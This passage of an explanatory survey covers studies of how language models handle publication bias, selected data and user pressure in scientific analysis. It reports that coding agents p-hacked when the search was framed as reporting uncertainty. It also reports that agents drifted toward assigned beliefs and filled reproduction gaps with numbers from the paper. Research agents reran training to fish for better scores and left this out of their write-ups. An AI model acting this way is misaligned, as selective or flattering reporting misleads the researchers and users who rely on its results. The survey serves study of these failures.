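Early language models did little to allow for publication bias. For *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models* (2023), Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues had ChatGPT and two science-focused models write summaries of medical evidence from memory, then showed them to 16 experts on systematic reviews. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question by a fixed procedure and judges how far to trust them. The experts' complaints included made-up references, strong conclusions without evidence, and the lack of any assessment of bias in the underlying studies.

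*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) introduced ConflictingQA, a dataset that pairs contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages that give opposite answers. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people consider important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. This is only indirect evidence about publication bias, because a page with many references can still rest on a selected set of studies. But a model that largely ignores whether a page cites studies is unlikely to allow for studies the page left out.

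### MedEvidence

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tests models on published science. Its 284 questions are based on individual findings from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation known for careful systematic reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model receives the studies that the Cochrane reviewers used, as full text where the licence allows and otherwise as abstracts. It must choose "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data", and an answer is correct if it matches the review.

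Of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. All the models got the same 53 questions wrong. Models that reasoned at length did not consistently beat those that didn't, and increasing a model's size beyond 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) helped little. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

A later version of the study compared the models with people. Three clinicians each answered 20 questions from the same material, taking about ten minutes per question, and averaged 72%, only about ten points above the best models. The questions are therefore hard for a qualified reader working quickly.

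Accuracy generally fell as the studies got longer, although it fell less for the very largest models. Most of the weakest models did better with only the abstracts, while the strongest usually did better with the full text. This matters for detecting bias because a full report may disclose missing data and unfavourable secondary results that an abstract has little room for.

Extra training on medical text did not help in any of the comparisons, and in most it lowered the score. Some of the poor performance came from failing to follow instructions. One medical model, OpenBioLLM 8B, never answered in the required form, so it scored zero. But even among valid answers from all the models, only about 58% were correct.

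### How MedEvidence measured scepticism

Polzak and colleagues conclude that, unlike human experts, all the models lacked scepticism towards weak studies. They inferred this from two patterns in the scores rather than measuring scepticism directly.

Cochrane authors often grade how certain they are of a finding, from high to very low. The models matched the reviews more often when the certainty was high and when more of the individual studies agreed with the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 got 92% right when every study agreed and 41% when none did.

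Both patterns would appear if models took each study at face value, but they have other explanations. A question is harder for any reader, sceptical or not, when no single study points to the right answer. The measure of agreement is also partly circular for DeepSeek V3. The researchers had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time, and counted a study as agreeing if that answer was correct. When a question has only one study, a study that "disagrees" is therefore one from which DeepSeek V3 had already drawn the wrong answer. The test is also designed on the assumption that the experts are more sceptical than the models, because the experts' conclusions are used as the correct answers.

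The models' choice of answers is better evidence. They tended to avoid answering "uncertain effect", did worst on the questions where that was the correct answer, and often answered "no difference" instead. One such question compares daily COVID-19 testing for pupils who had been near an infected person with sending them home for ten days. The only study, a trial, found no significant difference. The Cochrane authors called the effect uncertain because the estimate was imprecise and many test results for staff were missing. DeepSeek V3 had the full article, mentioned neither problem and answered "no difference". Every other model also got the question wrong.

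In another question that every model got wrong, a trial reported that fatigue fell significantly in patients taking methylphenidate, a stimulant, but not significantly in those taking a placebo. DeepSeek V3 relied on the comparison the researchers had chosen to report and concluded that the drug reduced fatigue. But the placebo group had also improved, and when the Cochrane reviewers compared the two groups directly, they found no difference.

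DeepSeek V3 also made the opposite mistake. Three trials tested whether a device that closes a hole in the heart prevents strokes better than drugs do. None found a significant benefit in its main analysis, and the review concluded that there was no difference. DeepSeek V3 called the effect uncertain because one trial had found a benefit in secondary analyses. Encouraging models to doubt more would not fix this kind of error.

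Prompting models to be more rigorous didn't work well either. When Polzak and colleagues told models to describe each study's design and grade its evidence before answering, accuracy still depended on the quality of the evidence. Some weak models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%.

None of this tests whether models allow for publication bias. The models received the studies that the reviewers had included, and they were never asked whether others might be missing. Publication bias can lower a Cochrane certainty grade, but so can small samples or poor design, and the results don't separate these causes. The benchmark also left out any review that included a study without an abstract in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. That rule would have removed most reviews that included unpublished trials, and those reviews could best show what a reader of the published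 record misses.

### Measuring how far each result moves a model

A test that scores only the final answer can't show how much weight a model gave to each study. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured that weight with a benchmark called EDB-Bio, which has 96,000 training cases from three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants go with which human traits.

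Each case has a hypothesis, such as "this drug reduces the activity of this gene in this type of cell". The researchers know whether it is true from an experiment that they hide from the model. The model sees up to 16 other results, some closely related to the hypothesis and some irrelevant, and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers reveal the results one at a time so they can see how much each one changes that probability.

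They measure the movement in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A model that goes from 50% to 80% has raised its odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a change of 6 decibans. The six heads from the coin example are worth about +12 decibans if the reader ignores selection and about −4 if the sender hides tails.

Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But their probabilities were poorly calibrated. On a standard score for forecasts, neither model did significantly better than someone who always answers 50%. Their probabilities were generally too low, and they reacted too strongly to individual results. Qwen3, an open model, overreacted most when it answered without reasoning. Its updates were then about eight times as large as the outcomes justified, so where it moved from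 50% to 80%, it should have moved to only about 54%.

Igoe and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen3, which they call Ibis0, by rewarding accurate probabilities. One version updated by close to the right amount. Another made the best forecasts overall but still overreacted to evidence, so a model can give good final probabilities without weighing each piece of evidence correctly.

The way the researchers built the cases may explain some of these errors. They chose the hypotheses so that half were true, but only about one in ten measurements in the raw data for the first two areas is positive. A model that expected that rate would start with odds about ten times too low for this test. This is not the full explanation, because telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat better calibrated but made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

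The researchers also set quotas for the number of significant results in each set of evidence, so some sets had many and others had none. A model that treats such a set as an ordinary sample will read too much into that number. This might explain part of the overreaction. If so, the models failed to allow for a kind of selection that the researchers didn't set out to study. Ibis0 trained on thousands of sets with the same quotas and could have learned to allow for them.

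The genetics cases come closest to publication bias. Their evidence comes from a catalogue of published associations, nearly all of them statistically significant. An entry can support a hypothesis or be irrelevant to it, but can't count directly against it. The catalogue is like the sender who reports heads and hides tails. Compared with a ranking by expert biologists, every model gave too much weight to results that linked the same genetic variant to some other trait. But the experiment didn't vary how entries were selected for the catalogue, so it can't show whether the models allowed for the missing negative results.

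Igoe and colleagues mention selective reporting only as future work. They suggest that the same method could measure how a model responds when a paper leaves out details or its authors have a conflict of interest. To test whether a model allows for publication bias, a researcher could show it the same published results twice, once with a note that the journal prints every study it receives and once with a note that the journal prints only significant results. The model should update by fewer decibans with the second note.

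### Do models inherit the skew?

Even a model that is given no studies to weigh has learned from the published literature in training. Lee argues that a model trained mostly on successful experiments will predict that most experiments succeed, and will be too optimistic about which research is worth doing. A similar argument is made about financial models trained mainly on text about surviving firms.

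Lee proposes a test but doesn't report running it. Models would estimate the chance of success for each of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from a public registry. They would see only what someone could have known at the start, such as the drug, the disease and the trial's design. Lee expects them to give high chances to many trials that failed. A second proposed experiment would test how a filtered literature in the prompt affects the models' judgement. The models would also see related trials, either only successful ones, only failed ones, or both. Lee predicts that seeing only the successes would make the estimates worse than seeing no related trials.

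The first test should use trials that finished after the model's training data ends, because the model may have read about the outcomes of earlier ones. Optimism could also come from somewhere other than the scientific literature, such as training that rewards encouraging answers. To help separate these causes, Lee suggests checking whether models overestimate success most in the fields with the strongest publication bias.

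The existing evidence is indirect and mixed. Lee cites work in which adding failed chemical reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions. This shows that failures are informative, but not that models trained without them are too optimistic. In EDB-Bio, the models' probabilities were too low, whereas a general bias toward predicting success would have made them too high. But EDB-Bio's hypotheses concern single laboratory measurements, and the models may have learned that most such measurements find nothing.

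### Grading trials for selective reporting

Bias can also enter within a single study. Researchers might measure pain on four scales and report only the one that improved. Systematic reviewers look for this when they grade a trial's risk of bias. Cochrane's current grading tool, RoB 2, covers five areas, including bias in the selection of the reported result. To judge this properly, a reviewer compares the published report with the protocol, the plan the researchers wrote beforehand.

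Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, gave four models from spring 2025 the full text of 200 trials, along with protocols where available. For half of the trials, the models used RoB 2, and the researchers compared the models' ratings with those in published reviews. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

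| Model | High-risk trials rated high-risk | Other trials rated high-risk | Kappa for overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 55% | 22% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 50% | 20% | 0.12 |
| Grok 3 | 20% | 11% | 0.09 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 5% | 1% | 0.13 |

A high-risk rating from ChatGPT o3 therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which is useful but weak evidence. Most of the models also gave the middle rating, "some concerns", to many trials that the human reviewers considered sound. But the human ratings are themselves an unreliable standard, since trained reviewers using RoB 2 typically agree with each other only at a kappa of 0.15 to 0.20, according to Nyrhi and colleagues.

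Most of the disagreement about selective reporting came from missing protocols. The models failed to retrieve public protocols even when the prompt told them to and they had correctly identified the trial's registration number. They then often raised a concern because they had no plan to compare with the report. When the researchers replaced those ratings with the human ones, kappa for selective reporting rose to about 0.95 for ChatGPT o3 and DeepSeek v3. This shows that the models rarely disagreed with the reviewers for any other reason, but not that they would have judged the protocols correctly, because replacing a model's answer with the reference answer is bound to raise agreement.

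The models' concern was also reasonable, because a reader without the plan can't rule out selective reporting. When a model names the missing document, the user knows what to look for. The researchers used the models through ordinary chat with no extra features. A current agent that can search the web would probably find many of the protocols.

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, got a more encouraging result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials. On selective reporting, the model agreed with the study's own three reviewers 93.8% of the time. But those reviewers had read only the main text of each paper and, like the model, had not used the trial protocols. The model agreed with the original Cochrane ratings 73.8% of the time, close to the three reviewers' 77.5%. Cochrane had rated only one of the 40 trials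 as high-risk for selective reporting, so the study provides little evidence about whether the model can catch serious cases.

*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* reports that three models matched human reviewers on about 93–98% of simple yes-or-no ratings of selective reporting and of randomisation, but were much less accurate about how serious the risk of bias was. Without separate hit and false-alarm rates, the 93–98% agreement could simply mean that reviewers rated nearly every trial as sound.

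Models seem to do best when the criteria are explicit. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* describes earlier work in which models were over 85% accurate on a simpler checklist whose answers they could extract from the text, but less accurate on RoB 2. Models still find judgement difficult when they are given the relevant passages. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini received the passages relevant to each question in 128 observational studies and matched the agreed rating 64.5% of the time, compared with 87.5–91.4% for individual human reviewers.

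Even a perfect score on any of these tests would not show that a model allows for publication bias. The tools grade one study at a time, and each published study in the worked example could earn a low-risk rating. The error comes from the absence of the unpublished studies, which nobody could grade.

### Building the tests into the procedure

No published study seems to have tested whether a model that reads a set of papers will raise publication bias unprompted. One way to avoid relying on the model to do so is to build the check into a fixed procedure. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does this in a pipeline that continually updates a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) of how well people perform tasks with the help of generative AI. AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify, and extract the numbers. The analysis then includes a funnel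 plot, Egger's test and trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the funnel, adds mirror images of studies on the other side, and recalculates the average.

By October 26, 2026, the pipeline had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Egger's test found strong asymmetry (p < 0.001), with smaller experiments reporting larger effects. The pipeline reports this asymmetry every time it runs, but a model asked to summarise the same papers might not have detected it.

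The pipeline doesn't settle what the asymmetry means. Trim-and-fill added no studies, so the estimate stayed at 0.53, but Vaccaro and colleagues write that this can't fully resolve the concern. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a significant Egger's test (p = 0.018) and no studies added by trim-and-fill. It attributes the asymmetry mainly to the small number of studies and the differences between them, and concludes that the risk of publication bias was low. The asymmetry could come from missing studies or from real differences between small and large studies, and the tests can't tell which.

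AutoAnalysis also selects its evidence in a way that its tests can't undo. It accepts only peer-reviewed papers and excludes preprints, working papers and theses, which are among the most likely places to find unpublished null results. After an initial database search, it finds new papers by following citations to and from those it has already accepted. If researchers cite positive findings more often, this will favour those findings further. Vaccaro and colleagues list the exclusion of unpublished work as a limitation. The persuasion meta-analysis instead calculated its results both with all the studies it found and with only the peer-reviewed ones.

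## Do models accept a skewed analysis because the user wants it?

AutoAnalysis reports any lopsided funnel it finds, whether or not anyone likes the result. In an ordinary conversation, nothing forces a model to mention such a problem, and the user may be hoping for a particular answer. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to want, could suppress a warning the model would otherwise give.

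### Why a warning might be missing

Suppose a user uploads the stricter hospital's 1,900 records, says she hopes to show that disease A protects against disease B, and gets an analysis that agrees with her. The model may not have detected that the file contains only patients. It may have detected this but left it out because she hoped for a particular result. Or it may have treated her view as evidence, assuming she knows more about these diseases than it does. Each explanation would need a different remedy, even though the reply could be identical in all three cases.

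An obvious first test is to give the model the same file with and without the user's stated hope for a particular result. If the model gives no warning either time, the hope didn't cause the omission. If the warning disappears only when the user states her hope, the model can detect the problem, but it may have left out the warning either to please her or because it treated her hope as evidence. Two more versions of the test would help separate these explanations. In one, the model is told that only an independent grader will read its answer, and in the other, that the user is usually wrong about such questions.

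| Why the model is silent | No stated hope | Stated hope | Stated hope, but only a grader reads the answer | Stated hope, from a user who is usually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't see the problem | No warning | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| It keeps quiet to please her | Warning | No warning | Warning | No warning |
| It takes her view as evidence | Warning | No warning | No warning | Warning |

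Real results would be harder to interpret, because a model could do all of these to some degree, and a habit of agreeing learned in training might persist when there is nobody to please. The experiment would also need a random sample of the town as a control. Nobody seems to have published the full set of comparisons for a selected sample, but several studies have made some of them for other analyses.

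### Asking for a significant result

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents p-hack, which means trying analyses until one crosses the threshold for statistical significance. Coding agents are language models that write and run code by themselves, and the ones tested ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex. They received data from four published political-science studies that had found little or no effect. Eight prompts combined two descriptions of the research with four levels of pressure. Each agent analysed each dataset ten times with each prompt, for a total of 640 sessions.

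Balani and Panda (2026) summarise the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*, a paper on their own related experiment. Both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When a prompt asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called the request scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented the search for significant results as a way of reporting uncertainty, they worked systematically through different specifications (choices of variables, sample and statistical model), and their estimates grew.

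The refusals show that the agents knew what p-hacking was, so ignorance can't explain what they did next. They seem to have recognised p-hacking when the request sounded like misconduct, but not when the same search was described in respectable terms. Requests of the second kind are hard to prevent because careful researchers do report how much their results vary across reasonable analyses, and the harm comes from reporting only one end of that range.

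The estimates moved further when the study's design left the analyst more freedom. To see why, suppose the true effect is zero, and an agent runs 20 specifications, each with a standard error of 0.1, and reports the largest estimate. If the correlation between any two estimates is 0.9, the largest will average about 0.06, but if the correlation is 0.5, it will average about 0.13. Reasonable analyses of a randomised experiment usually give similar answers, so picking the largest estimate inflates the result only a little. In an observational study, the choice of control variables can change the answer considerably. *Inference after coding agents* tries to correct this inflation by replaying the agent many times, but an ordinary reader sees only the reported estimate.

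### Changing the facts or only the tone

Asher and colleagues pressed models only towards finding significance, whereas Balani and Panda also asked a model to criticise results. They wrote four summaries of invented results: a real effect, an apparent effect that vanished once the analysis controlled for response length, a null result from a study large enough to detect an effect, and a null result from a study too small to be conclusive. Each summary came with one of four instructions, none of which asked the model to say anything false: describe the results neutrally, be completely honest, look only for weaknesses, or build the most persuasive case that the findings mattered.

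The model answered each of the 16 combinations 30 times, giving 480 responses. A second language model, given the correct interpretation, judged whether each response had changed the factual conclusion and whether it had changed the tone.

| Results in the summary | Neutral: facts / tone changed | Honest: facts / tone changed | Look for weaknesses: facts / tone changed | Look for significance: facts / tone changed |
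|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 97% / 100% | 3% / 47% |
| Effect explained by response length | 0% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 83% | 0% / 13% |
| Null, large study | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 7% / 100% | 0% / 90% |
| Null, small study | 3% / 3% | 13% / 7% | 70% / 100% | 100% / 97% |

The tone of responses changed far more often than their facts did. A response could report the large study's null result correctly and still sound much more excited or defensive than the data justified. Scoring only the conclusion would not detect this, and a busy reader who remembers the tone but forgets the conclusion would not notice it either.

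Balani and Panda write that two cells, those at 97% and 100%, account for nearly all the factual errors, but by their own percentages those cells contain 59 of the 88 errors. Another 21 came from asking the model to look for weaknesses in the small study.

The 100% figure does not show the model telling users what they wanted to hear. The user wanted a positive finding. Most of the responses correctly declined to claim one, but they wrongly called the result a credible null, when a study of that size could not rule out a real effect. Across all 480 responses, the judge found only five that made a result look better than it was. The strongest distortion that did follow the user's wishes made a result look worse. When told to find fault with a real effect, the model cited the sample size or the suspicious uniformity of the results and concluded that the effect might not be trustworthy. Part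 of this is obedience, since the instruction was to focus exclusively on weaknesses.

The row on response length is the most relevant to selection effects, and there the model never changed the facts in 120 responses. This is encouraging, but the summary appears to have already marked the effect as failing that check. A model that keeps reporting a problem someone has pointed out may still miss one that nobody has mentioned. Balani and Panda also don't name the model they tested, so we can't easily tell which other systems the percentages apply to.

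### Estimates that stayed put and verdicts that moved

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents carry out a whole analysis, from raw data to written conclusion. The task came from a well-known exercise in which 73 research teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and got estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. The agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each repeated the exercise 20 times with each of three prompts. Alizadeh and colleagues separately examined the agents' methods, the resulting estimates, and the verdicts in the written conclusions.

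One prompt began by telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from two to five of Claude Code's 20 runs and from three to four of Codex's, which chance could easily explain. The agents seemed to change their methods. Claude Code, for example, included more countries, and Codex used more elaborate statistical models. But none of the individual changes was statistically detectable, so some of this may be ordinary variation between runs.

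Human teams opposed to immigration had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. Ideology shifted the estimates slightly, but it didn't change how many teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, which was two of 24 in each group.

Another prompt gave the agent an instruction instead of a belief, asking it to try alternative defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code's share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change that could be due to chance. Its supportive verdicts rose from two of 20 to 18 of 20, while Codex's rose only from three to five.

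Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to plans that lacked a decision rule. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans set a rule in advance for what would count as support, such as at least four of six coefficients being negative and significant. With the instruction to select, only eight of 20 did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule found support.

The same counts show that this can't be the whole explanation. None of the 11 runs with a rule found support under the neutral prompt, but at least six of the eight with a rule did when instructed to select. Three runs loosened their criterion, and only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule the agent had set in advance. Including a rule in the plan apparently helped little when the agent could ignore it in the conclusion.

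Even if the individual estimates are sound, selecting among them removes most of the verdict's value to a reader who doesn't know about the prompt. If the hypothesis is false, as most of the estimates suggest, Claude Code reports support 10% of the time with the neutral prompt and 90% of the time with the instruction to select. In the best case, where it always reports support for true hypotheses, a supportive verdict has a likelihood ratio of 10 with the neutral prompt and 1.1 with the instruction to select.

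The experiment tested two agents on one research question, and only one agent changed its verdicts much. The prompt also openly asked for selection, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models respond to a user who merely sounds hopeful.

A companion study, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), tested the effect of a similar instruction. When the materials were insufficient to reproduce published results, both agents correctly reported under neutral prompts that they could not finish. Under prompts that pushed them to confirm the paper, they filled the gaps with numbers from its PDF. According to *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a guide for users of Codex, that agent's detection of non-reproducible tasks fell from 90% to 60% under such prompts, while its accuracy on reproducible ones rose from 62.1% to 74.1%. A test limited to reproducible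 tasks would have shown only the improvement. The agents could evidently detect the problem, but the comparison doesn't show whether they filled the gaps because the user wanted confirmation or because they treated the paper as reliable.

### When the agent has to pick one number

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a belief about the same immigration question and got a different result. They told half of the agents to favour immigration and half to oppose it. They asked all of them to analyse the data rigorously and told none to find a particular answer. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A gap of 0.008 remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes.

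The procedure may explain much of the disagreement with Alizadeh and colleagues, who averaged every estimate an agent produced. In Miao and colleagues' study, each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, seeing all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 to report. The two groups were almost identical at first but diverged over the rounds, and the final choice widened the gap further. The studies also used different models, and Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none.

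The agents' notes show how the drift happened. Two agents with opposite beliefs about immigration found essentially the same negative association. The agent opposed to immigration accepted it as a finding. The agent in favour wrote that differences between countries probably distorted it, and added controls. That objection is reasonable, but the agent might not have raised it if the result had been welcome. Selective use of a reasonable objection is hard to catch, and 86% of the reports passed a methodological review by another AI model.

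Warnings about selection could go wrong in the same way. A model might point out that a file contains only hospital patients when the user dislikes the correlation, but not when she likes it. Its overall hit rate would look respectable, so a test would have to report hit rates separately for welcome and unwelcome results to reveal the difference.

In both studies, the belief was part of the role the agent was playing. Neither tested how a model responds when a user states her own view and asks for an independent opinion.

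### Is agreement sometimes just updating?

A model needs to give some weight to what users tell it in order to be useful. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models defer to users' false beliefs largely because they treat users' statements as evidence and give them too much weight.

In one experiment, two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) answered multiple-choice questions that they were able to answer correctly. A sentence added to each question attributed a plausible wrong answer to the user, a friend, a professor or a textbook. The models followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers, models that changed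 their answers usually sided with the professor. The user had somewhat more influence than the friend, so the speaker's identity matters a little, apart from any sign of expertise.

Shapira and colleagues also ran the private-grader comparison described above. The user's false belief had about the same effect whether the user or only a grader would see the answer, as expected if the models treated the belief as evidence. But the models were told in both conditions that only factual correctness affected their score, so neither condition gave much incentive for flattery. The models also answered with a single letter, so the results can't show whether a model that gave the user's answer would have added a warning.

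If the updating account is right, reducing sycophancy may also make models less responsive to credible sources. In a further test, where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, so Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Each model was about 1.3 times as likely to follow a credible source as to follow the user, so by that measure Opus 5 was less willing to adopt suggestions in general but no better at distinguishing between sources. Prompts warning the models against sycophancy also made them less likely to follow both users and credible sources.

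Experiments on the weights of two small open models support the same conclusion. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts and reference works. A separate search for the weights behind deference to reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000. Repeating the original search with new examples gave 70–85% overlap, so the two behaviours only partly depend on the same weights.

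### What a hopeful user's statement is worth

We can test the updating defence on the user with the 1,900 hospital records. In an earlier example, selection was 20 times as likely as a real protective link to explain such data. Her statement would make the two explanations equally likely only if she were 20 times as likely to make it when the link is real as when selection produced the apparent link.

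Her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1 if she formed it by looking at this file, because she would have seen the same correlation and formed the same opinion either way. A model that counts both the file and her reading of it counts the file twice. Her opinion would add evidence if it came from somewhere else, such as years of treating people who never went to hospital.

Her account of how the records were collected, however, is evidence. If she says they are a random sample of the town, and people are nine times as likely to say that when the link is real as when selection produced it, the odds for selection fall from 20:1 to about 2:1. A good model should then move at least partway toward her view and check whether the file fits her description.

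Her hope is very weak evidence for the link, and may even count against it. People who want a result sometimes pick the dataset that shows it. If that makes a selected file twice as likely, the odds for selection double to 40 to 1. A model that updated properly would therefore be slightly more inclined to ask where the records came from after hearing what she wanted. If it becomes less inclined to ask, it has updated in the wrong direction and the updating defence fails.

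The account may also not apply to this case, because someone who uploads her own analysis and hopes it holds up is asking for feedback as much as for a fact. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that deferring to false claims and overpraising a user's work share a mechanism.

### Models that push back on nonsense

Some models have become much more willing to challenge a user. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench contains 100 questions that use real terminology in ways that make no sense, across software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models judge whether each answer clearly rejects the premise, partly challenges it or accepts it. According to Arena, a site that compares AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the premises, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 rejected 43%. OpenAI's models improved from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4. Google's rose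 from 15% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Progress is uneven even within a company. The chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 34% of the premises, according to Gostev's project page. These figures predate the leading models of late 2026.

An independent critique, *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the score mixes noticing nonsense with refusing to go along with it. One question asked about "fiduciary intensity", an invented legal measure. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it. All three judges counted the answer as a failure. A search for similar explicit phrases found them in only about 6% of failed answers.

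The scoring also tends to penalize long answers, in which a brief objection can get lost. Arena reports that letting models reason for longer often lowered their scores, and the critique found that reasoning made the answers of most models outside the Claude family longer. Some of the apparent decline may therefore reflect style. Still, an objection buried in a page of confident calculation is of little use to the user. Because every question is nonsense, the benchmark also can't measure how often models wrongly object to sensible questions.

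This skill probably doesn't carry over to selected data. A model that knows the vocabulary can find the flaw in a nonsense question by reading it. The hospital user's question makes sense, and so does every row of her file, but some people are missing from the file. The agents in the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model that rejected 91% of the nonsense questions, and they still drifted towards the beliefs they had been given. Claude Fable 5, a later model from the same company, mentioned few of the faults in bluffbench2 unprompted, even though no user there was hoping for a particular answer.

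Researchers could directly test a case between those extremes, in which the user describes her file as a random sample of residents but the file's name mentions hospital admissions. The prompt now contains a false premise, which a model trained to challenge false premises could catch. If the model warns her in this case but not when she uploads the same file without describing it and asks about A and B, it has learned to dispute what users say but not to ask how their data were collected.

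## Can selective reporting by AI research agents be caught and corrected?

When a model analyses a user's file, whoever collected the data may already have introduced a selection effect. An AI research agent, which plans experiments, runs them and writes up the results with little human help, can also introduce one, because it decides which results the reader sees. Some coding agents searched for significant results when prompted to, but an agent can create a selection effect without such a prompt by running many analyses and reporting only the best.

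### What twenty tries do to a result

Suppose an agent analyses pure noise with the usual 5% significance threshold, so each analysis has a 5% chance of giving a false finding. If it runs 20 independent analyses, the probability that none is significant is 0.95^20 = 0.36, so it gets at least one significant result 64% of the time. With 100 analyses, that rises to 99.4%.

If an analysis reaches significance 80% of the time when an effect is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, a significant result from a single planned analysis has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16 in favour of the effect. If the agent ran twenty analyses and would have reported any significant result, it was almost certain to get one if the effect is real and 64% likely to if it isn't, so the ratio is only 1/0.64 = 1.6. A reader who started at even odds should then be 61% sure of the effect, but will be 94% sure if they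 don't know about the other nineteen analyses.

If there is no real effect, twenty independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false finding. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which makes the chance lower, but an agent can run hundreds of them in the time a person needs for a few.

Repeating an identical experiment and reporting only the best run has the same effect. A machine-learning method's score varies between training runs because training involves random choices. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true average. A useless change will usually appear to beat the old method if the agent runs the change ten times, reports the best score, and runs the old method only once.

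### Reruns that the write-ups left out

Two agents did something like this in a test by the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new training technique, and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

When the agents struggled to make progress, they reran near-identical training runs and benefited from the random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention its own. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye counted only improvements within the scope of the task and allowed for slower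 training. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both write-ups also described the agents' techniques in detail without making clear that these did little or relied on earlier work. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so they resemble the filtered evidence that Yudkowsky's clever arguer supplies. Readers could discover the problem only from the transcripts, which show that both agents knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Teaching the agents about selection effects would therefore probably not have helped.

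Agents don't always report selectively. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers read the raw model calls and all the code behind two agent-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Seven of 11 people asked had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking, but the agents dropped their more marketable early claims and reported negative results. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents are this careful.

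### Giving the best candidate the worst score

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for selection in two open-source systems that write machine-learning papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Machine-learning researchers usually train models on one part of their data, use a second part (the validation set) to choose between them, and measure the chosen model once on a third (the test set). If they choose by test score instead, the winning score is partly luck.

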